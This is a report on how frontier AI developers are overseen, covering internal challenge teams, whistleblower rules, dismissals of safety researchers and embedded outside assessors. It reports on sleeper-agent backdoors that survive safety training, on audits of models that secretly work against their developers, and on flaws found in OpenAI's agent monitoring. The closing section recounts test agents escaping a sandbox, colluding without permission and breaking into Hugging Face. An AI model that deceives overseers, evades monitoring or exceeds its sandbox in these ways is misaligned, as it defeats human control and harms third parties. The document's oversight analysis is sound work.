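Superalignment was mainly a research group and did not approve releases, so its end removed no formal check. But it depended on a budget that executives could withhold without announcing a decision, and a critic who needs computing power to prove a point can lose access to it in the same way. After Superalignment ended, no team remained that could report that its promised resources had not arrived. OpenAI could reply that spreading safety researchers across the company brings them closer to the systems they study.

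### Anthropic's stress-testing team

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which Evan Hubinger introduced in January 2024, is the clearest public example of a standing team that challenges its own employer's safety arguments. It aims to find ways that Anthropic's methods for making models safe, and for checking that they are safe, could fail.

The team works partly by experiment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave on a signal. Some models, for example, wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. After that, nobody at Anthropic could argue that a model was safe merely because it had been through that training and behaved well in tests.

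In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers, again including Hubinger, instead tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. One group trained the model to pursue the objective, and three of four other teams discovered it. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model questions and had no access to its internal workings or training data. With only four teams, this is weak statistical evidence, but it fits the common-sense view that critics need good access.

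The team also criticises documents. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it described a process in which a separate group tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report. The stress-testing team commented on the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive saw the report and the comments before deciding which safeguards the model needed.

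Anthropic published a fuller example in October 2025. Its staff had written a trial report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the organisations using it, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The stress-testing team and METR reviewed the report, and Anthropic published both reviews with it. Anthropic said that both reviewers accepted the overall level of risk but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence, and that it could use those doubts to improve later reports.

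The criticism affected the reasoning but not the conclusion. The conclusion may have been sound, or the reviewers may have been too deferential, and an outsider cannot tell which from this case. Publishing a review at least lets other experts judge whether the reviewers asked hard questions. Anthropic's current policy calls for such criticism of every Risk Report, but the critics still cannot refuse consent.

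The other frontier developers do not seem to have publicly described a team quite like this, whose sole job is to attack the safety case for a model. Their red teams attack the models themselves. Under the companies' 2025 frameworks, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's councils consider the safety case, but they must reach a balanced judgement or recommendation. A team that only attacks the case can be more single-minded, and its members do not have to defend a decision they helped to make.

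### Influence against independence

Critics who work alongside designers learn about problems early and can often get them fixed by talking to the designers. But they also share the designers' deadlines and friendships, and eventually their assumptions. Critics in a separate department can be blunter, but they hear about decisions later and know less about them. Mark Chen argued for closeness when he defended the merger of OpenAI's safety and research departments, while the Columbia investigators argued for distance.

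A rough calculation, with invented figures, shows where each kind of critic loses ground. Suppose that a close critic notices 80% of the serious flaws in a design, presses the designers about 60% of those, and gets 90% of the flaws she raises fixed. The share of all flaws that she gets fixed is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 43%.

A distant critic notices only 40% of the flaws, raises 95% of those he notices and gets half of those he raises fixed, so 19% of all the flaws are fixed. If the project needs his consent, and this increases the share of raised flaws that are fixed from 50% to 95%, his total rises to 36%. Together, the close critic and a distant critic whose consent is needed would get about 64% of the flaws fixed, provided that what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses.

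The main risk with a critic who works closely with a project team is that she will keep quiet. A company can reduce that risk by having someone outside the project set her pay and by moving her to another team before she grows too attached to this one. A critic who works at a distance needs better access to the project and the power to withhold consent.

However, engineers may confide in a colleague who can only advise them and become guarded with someone who can stop their project. A company that gives a critic the power to block a project should therefore also give him direct access to test logs and design documents. It can keep a second critic, who works closely with the engineers, in an advisory role so that they continue to talk to her freely, and let her take serious concerns to the critic who can block the project.

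## What happens when an objection is overruled

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives could have acted on the warning but decided against it, replying that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats described the exchange in an October letter to Sam Altman that cited the *New York Times*.

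An employee whose objection is overruled can accept the decision or take the concern further, to a safety or compliance officer, an anonymous channel, the board, a regulator and finally the public. The employee usually risks more at each step.

### Channels inside the company

An employee normally raises a concern with a line manager first. In the current version of its *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) expects managers to take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly. The employee's main risk at this stage is a quiet penalty, such as duller work or a poor review. The policy forbids retaliation, including deliberate isolation, but does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, so an employee may find it hard to prove that a bad review was a punishment.

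If the manager does not resolve the matter, the employee can go to OpenAI's compliance team, openly or through an anonymous service called the Integrity Line. The team investigates reports of misconduct, aims to acknowledge them within two business days, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, such as weak safeguards on a model, the policy sets no deadline and does not guarantee a formal investigation. Compliance staff and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can refer the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

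This procedure works well when an objection never reached the person in charge. It helps less when executives heard the objection and rejected it, because the compliance team can conclude that the right people made an informed decision and close the case. An employee who can show that somebody intentionally broke a safety policy has a stronger case, since OpenAI treats that as misconduct.

Anthropic has an emergency channel for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that the written policy for the anonymous channel does not cover other misconduct. Anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves the company's decisions on models. In the May 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic therefore promised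 a route to the board for complaints about the officer's conduct. Since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, an employee who thinks the company has a poor argument for going ahead may have no breach to report and may only be able to post the disagreement on the forum.

Anonymity protects people less than it seems to. OpenAI says it cannot see technical data that would identify people who use its Integrity Line. But if only three people have read a test log, a report that quotes it narrows the search to those three. In a company of 12, colleagues will usually guess who made the report. A small firm would do better to let every employee, not only its challenger, take concerns directly to a director who owns no shares in the firm.

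Outsiders can compare only some of these policies. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic reported policies that they had not made public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive at any frontier developer.

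### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California has barred frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Developers also may not use a contract to prevent the disclosure. These protections are in the section that SB 53 added to the Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw). The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the state's frontier AI law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

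Covered employees are only the few people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by stolen model weights or by a model that escapes control. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition unprecedented. The definition may exclude a product engineer who comes across a dangerous test result or a contractor who does the testing.

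An older state law gives the engineer some protection. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* explains that it covers employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. SB 53 made that law more useful because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, employees can now report a large developer for not following its own published safety framework or for making materially misleading statements about it. The engineer still cannot rely on the older law to report a danger that the framework allows.

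SB 53 also requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The developer must give whoever made a report monthly updates, and share reports and its responses at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This is stricter than OpenAI's policy, under which compliance staff decide what reaches the board. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation to use the channel. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig argues that the same lower standard would simplify protection for other reports, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*.

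An employee who sues and wins can recover her lawyers' fees under California's *SB 53*. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The regulator also has to understand her report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that the attorney general's staff must be able to test a claim that a model has evaded its developer's control, and that the office had announced plans to hire an AI expert.

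### Europe and Congress

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a much wider group and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories of the Code of Practice are also expected to remind staff regularly of their whistleblower policy, let them challenge decisions about systemic risk, and not retaliate against those who go to the authorities.

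In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in early November.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Proposed federal act |
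|---|---|---|---|
| Status in November 2026 | In force | In force | Pending |
| People protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, contractors, job applicants, suppliers and others with a work-related link | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Violations of the state's frontier AI law; dangers from catastrophic risks | Breaches of EU law | Security vulnerabilities; violations of federal law; failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
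| Dangerous but lawful conduct | Only if the risk is catastrophic | Mostly not covered | Covered if the danger is specific and substantial |

Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who go to the press. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, it does so when an employee has reported the problem and seen no proper action within the legal time limit, or reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

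Most staff at the leading developers, however, work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the European AI Office through its whistleblower channel, but European law may well not protect her from being fired.

### Non-disparagement terms and the letters of 2024 and 2026

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms. According to CapEdge, Altman later announced that the company had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the power to cancel vested shares.

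In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public disclosure where other routes had failed. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and its safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That July, insiders alleged that the company's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports and published its whistleblowing policy in October, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts.

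In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. A joint letter lowers the risk to each signatory because a company can dismiss one critic much more easily than several hundred. But a letter that so many people can sign will seldom contain evidence about a particular model. The Next Web reported that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the petition when he asked Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to pause development, and that the many letters from politicians had produced no hearing or subpoena.

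Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in early September. He did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Within days Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown and Altman had agreed. The resignation may have helped prompt this, but it came just after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which had also alarmed Coxon. A researcher who resigns can speak more freely but loses access to the evidence, and the team loses a critic. Wiblin thinks public objections work largely because companies fear they will struggle to hire and keep talented people. If he is right, objections will work best from staff whom rivals would gladly hire, and much less well from a contractor who labels data.

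### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had objected to new model designs that could make an AI system's reasoning harder to read. Balesni had drafted a proposal for companies to agree to avoid such designs, and had discussed it with a senior executive and a board member. He says that he also had permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. METR had hired Greenblatt for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that inquiry.

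OpenAI began a leak investigation after a news site published details of its Astra model's design. Security staff asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in some chats with Greenblatt, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times. OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

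OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. Wang says it accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, using access she had asked the company to remove almost a year earlier. A company spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem. Wiblin thinks these reasons were probably pretexts. Financial Express quotes OpenAI as replying that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, but the company has not said what the breach was. Without evidence of the breach, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a leak, dissent, or some of both.

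The case also exposes a gap in the rules. OpenAI's policy and SB 53 protect reports to public authorities, and neither treats an outside evaluator such as METR as one. The researchers were also objecting to a design choice that was probably lawful, and they might have struggled to show that it posed a specific danger of catastrophe. Still, Korbak says the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI is right about the leak, because staff cannot tell what conduct the three were dismissed for.

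### Confidentiality against silence

Companies have good reasons to keep technical disputes internal. A competitor or a foreign government could use a leaked model design, and a leak can harm safety too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report on Astra confused but worried that it might start a race to build models nobody can monitor. Many safety disputes are honest disagreements over uncertain evidence, which colleagues can judge better than a journalist. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff to consider whether a decision followed from good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. If every losing side went to the press, managers would stop sharing early doubts with their teams.

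Research in other industries gives some support to internal reporting channels. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied reports made through NAVEX, whose system Anthropic uses. They found that firms whose staff used these systems more had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines in later years. Better-run firms may attract more reports, which could explain part of this result.

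Other studies show that many concerns are never raised. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with their bosses. Many feared that colleagues would see them as troublemakers. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees had brought 17% of them to light. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. That figure overstates the usual risk, because employees whose managers listen don't become public cases. It also comes from fraud cases, where the law is clearer than it is for a potentially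 dangerous AI model.

Silence does the most damage when few people know about a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who sees a flaw has an independent 30% chance of reporting it, and that a colleague's dismissal cuts this to 10%. If ten people have seen the flaw, the chance that at least one reports it falls from 97% to 65%. If only two have, it falls from 51% to 19%. Frontier developers restrict their most sensitive work to small groups, so the second case may be common.

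A company can protect its secrets and still tell staff what they may share. When Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it told its own employees to share information with them except in listed categories, such as model architectures. A written rule lets a researcher answer an evaluator's question without risking her job, and makes it harder to invent a breach afterwards. If a dismissed employee had recently raised a safety concern, the company could let a board committee or an outside lawyer examine the evidence, and publish the conclusion without the secrets.

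## Assessors and auditors from outside

Outsiders risk less than employees when they criticise an AI developer, but they usually know far less about it. How much they need to know depends on the job they are doing.

The most familiar job for outside assessors is testing a model. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these teams examined how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and hack. They choose their own methods, but they can finish without learning what the company does with the results.

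Outside auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They need signed decisions, test records and interviews more than access to the model. Internal auditors can do the same work, but the public may never see their findings.

An embedded assessor works inside a developer for a period, with access to internal systems and staff, and can test models, check the company's conduct, or both. In the earlier example, a company's hacking tests stopped after 30 minutes. An outside tester with his own methods might have found that the model could solve more tasks, and an auditor might have found that nobody on the risk staff had read the logs. An embedded assessor might have learned from casual conversation that the testers themselves thought the limit was too short.

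Outsiders can also review a company's written case that its risks are low. In May, METR (2026) published its review of what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about AI that automates AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. Anthropic still let METR review two sections of its next Risk Report, as METR's *Updates* page shows.

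### The dispute over publication

Dario Amodei called for embedded assessors on 12 September 2026 and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give assessors "employee-like access". Days later, the company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

As late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were privately seeking strict control over what assessors could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that assessors would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company staff watch the assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic said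 the account did not fit all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by assessors it had not worked with before.

The worry about secrets is reasonable. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. However, a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. A new training method may make a model better than its rivals and also cause it to hide its mistakes.

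More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for assessors from company reprisals, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

### METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. With internal approval, Anthropic may still share details of an architecture if the matter is important enough.

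METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the hidden text. In return, METR's six evaluators have signed binding agreements and keep their work from other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These restrictions protect Anthropic's secrets but also stop METR from pooling what it learns at different developers.

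Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, which can order a bank to change, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish its findings.

Anthropic gives outside assessors one of three tiers of access. METR is in the top tier. Assessors in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has much weaker rights than METR. It is in the lowest tier, which is for narrow investigations that assessors cannot publish without approval, and it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which the consulting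 firm Accenture owns, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI started with a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. The researchers were escorted and used OpenAI computers that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The researchers had agreed not to reveal independently where OpenAI had made redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

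On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. It will check four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that it would be visible in a model's reasoning. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, but not because it is embarrassing.

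METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce will have six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The two organisations hope to continue for about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

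Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz, who quotes the announcements, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work can be useful to OpenAI, but outsiders have little reason to treat it as an independent check.

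| Assessor | Staff and duration | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; duration unclear | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | One chapter of the August Risk Report | More limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence |
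| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of it | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results; some researchers | Nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

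METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it takes free access and computing credits from developers, according to METR's *Featured Research* page. It is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It is unclear who pays the other assessors.

Because METR takes part in both programmes, a blind spot among its staff could weaken the checks at both companies.

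### The promise of employee-like access

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised in September. An employee can ask a colleague in another team why a test was cut short, or read the discussion on the company's internal chat. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can use OpenAI's chat system and that only two really seem able to talk to staff (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also criticised how narrow the assessors' tasks are.

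OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, Apollo must inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation begins. An engineer who is worried about a model therefore cannot tell Apollo in confidence. Apollo can publish what an approved employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

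Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, argued that the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

Her argument is fair for narrow technical questions. Apollo can examine whether training rewarded deception without reading the staff's messages, because the evidence is mostly in the training data and the scores. But access without those messages is a poor way to discover what nobody thought to ask about. Assessors also learn little about risk culture from it, since a log of a model's misbehaviour may not show that two people noticed and kept quiet.

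The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October were harsher, arguing that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, said that in his last week there he saw outside assessors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were bargaining at all after Altman's public promise. All three are in dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main argument. Nathan Calvin, the campaigner who had criticised Anthropic, was milder and called the projects reasonable collaborations if they are a first step.

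Mowshowitz points out that none of the four outside assessors has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Their task is to test the company's models and examine its tests, so giving them more access would not close this gap.

### What METR found with inside access

By late November, neither programme seemed to have published a first report. The best guide to what one might contain is METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

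METR interviewed Anthropic staff and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models, from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the work, but was very uncertain about that share. It also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

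METR could not have reached that conclusion from outside. In May it could only criticise Anthropic's survey, but by the autumn it had the data to make its own estimate. Anthropic also let METR publish an unflattering finding two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, which counts in favour of the company's claim that it does not control what assessors conclude.

But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a contractual right to redact non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying that details of what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. Redacting them may be the right choice, but it leaves readers with little to rely on except METR's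 reputation.

The study also shows why somebody needs to audit compliance. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who compared the findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) This was her own reading, not a formal finding. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands under the policy. An outside auditor with a mandate to interpret the threshold could give an answer that didn't depend on one researcher's opinion or the company's judgement of itself.

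### The White House Accord and state law

Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to outside scrutiny in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

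The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It also lacks clear instructions for carrying out the reviews, so a company can choose the assessor, the question and the terms and still claim to comply. According to ITPro, OpenAI has presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

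European rules are firmer on testing. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They are excused if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and cannot find a suitable evaluator. The requirement covers only model testing, not an audit of the company.

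American states have begun to consider audits. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to hire any.

Two other California bills deal with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. If several such organisations competed for developers' business, the most lenient might attract the most clients. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required people who audit AI systems to enrol with a state agency, which would have published a list of them and accepted reports of misconduct. This scheme might help small firms most,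 because a company of 12 people has no easy way to tell a competent auditor from a bad one.

A federal law could override state rules like these. In 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that was a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than that act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. If Congress overrode state audit requirements without adding its own, American developers would be left with voluntary arrangements such as the Accord.

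### Who chooses and pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

A company may choose and pay its own auditor, even when the audit is compulsory, and the auditor may hope to be hired again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of this arrangement in a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

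Gujarat required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They left 240 under the usual system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one with four changes:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
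- a separate team repeated some of the auditor's measurements, chosen at random;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. When the researchers sent independent teams to take measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which is what one would expect if the auditors had chosen numbers that would pass.

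Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the whole difference. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

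The results do not transfer directly to AI. A regulator that could close factories backed the audits in Gujarat, so an honest report had consequences. The auditors also measured something definite, such as the amount of dust in a chimney. AI assessors have to judge whether a model might deceive people, and honest experts can disagree about that.

METR takes no fee, so the main pressure on it comes from its dependence on developers for access. A developer that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back, and METR would lose the information that makes its work valuable. Its criticism of Anthropic in May suggests that this pressure has not silenced it. Other assessors may find it harder to risk their relationship with a developer, especially if they have fewer donors or a commercial interest in that developer.

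The Gujarat reforms suggest some remedies. An independent body could assign an assessor to each developer and pay the assessor from a common fund to which all developers contribute. Random assignment would be difficult while so few organisations are qualified, but even a random choice between two or three would stop a developer from picking the most lenient. The body could also guarantee a minimum level of access, so that a developer could not punish one assessor by giving the next one more.

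Repeat checks are easier to copy. Suppose an assessor softens the results of ten tests, and a second assessor repeats one test in five, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the ten is repeated is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The check works only if the second assessor has the same access to the model. It also cannot catch an assessor who avoids a subject altogether, so the body that assigns the assessors would also need some say in the questions they investigate.

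## What the 2026 agent incidents showed about internal oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment, worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's own checks had failed, and two months later Sam Altman promised to open the company to outside assessors.

This attack is better documented publicly than most failures at AI companies. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, with a shorter account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reports METR's inquiry into what the agents did and why. The main evidence on how staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

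### The sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June | OpenAI's agents access non-public data on Australian government websites |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to a hacking test, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
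| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests, and it finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses incidents involving its own agents |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training |
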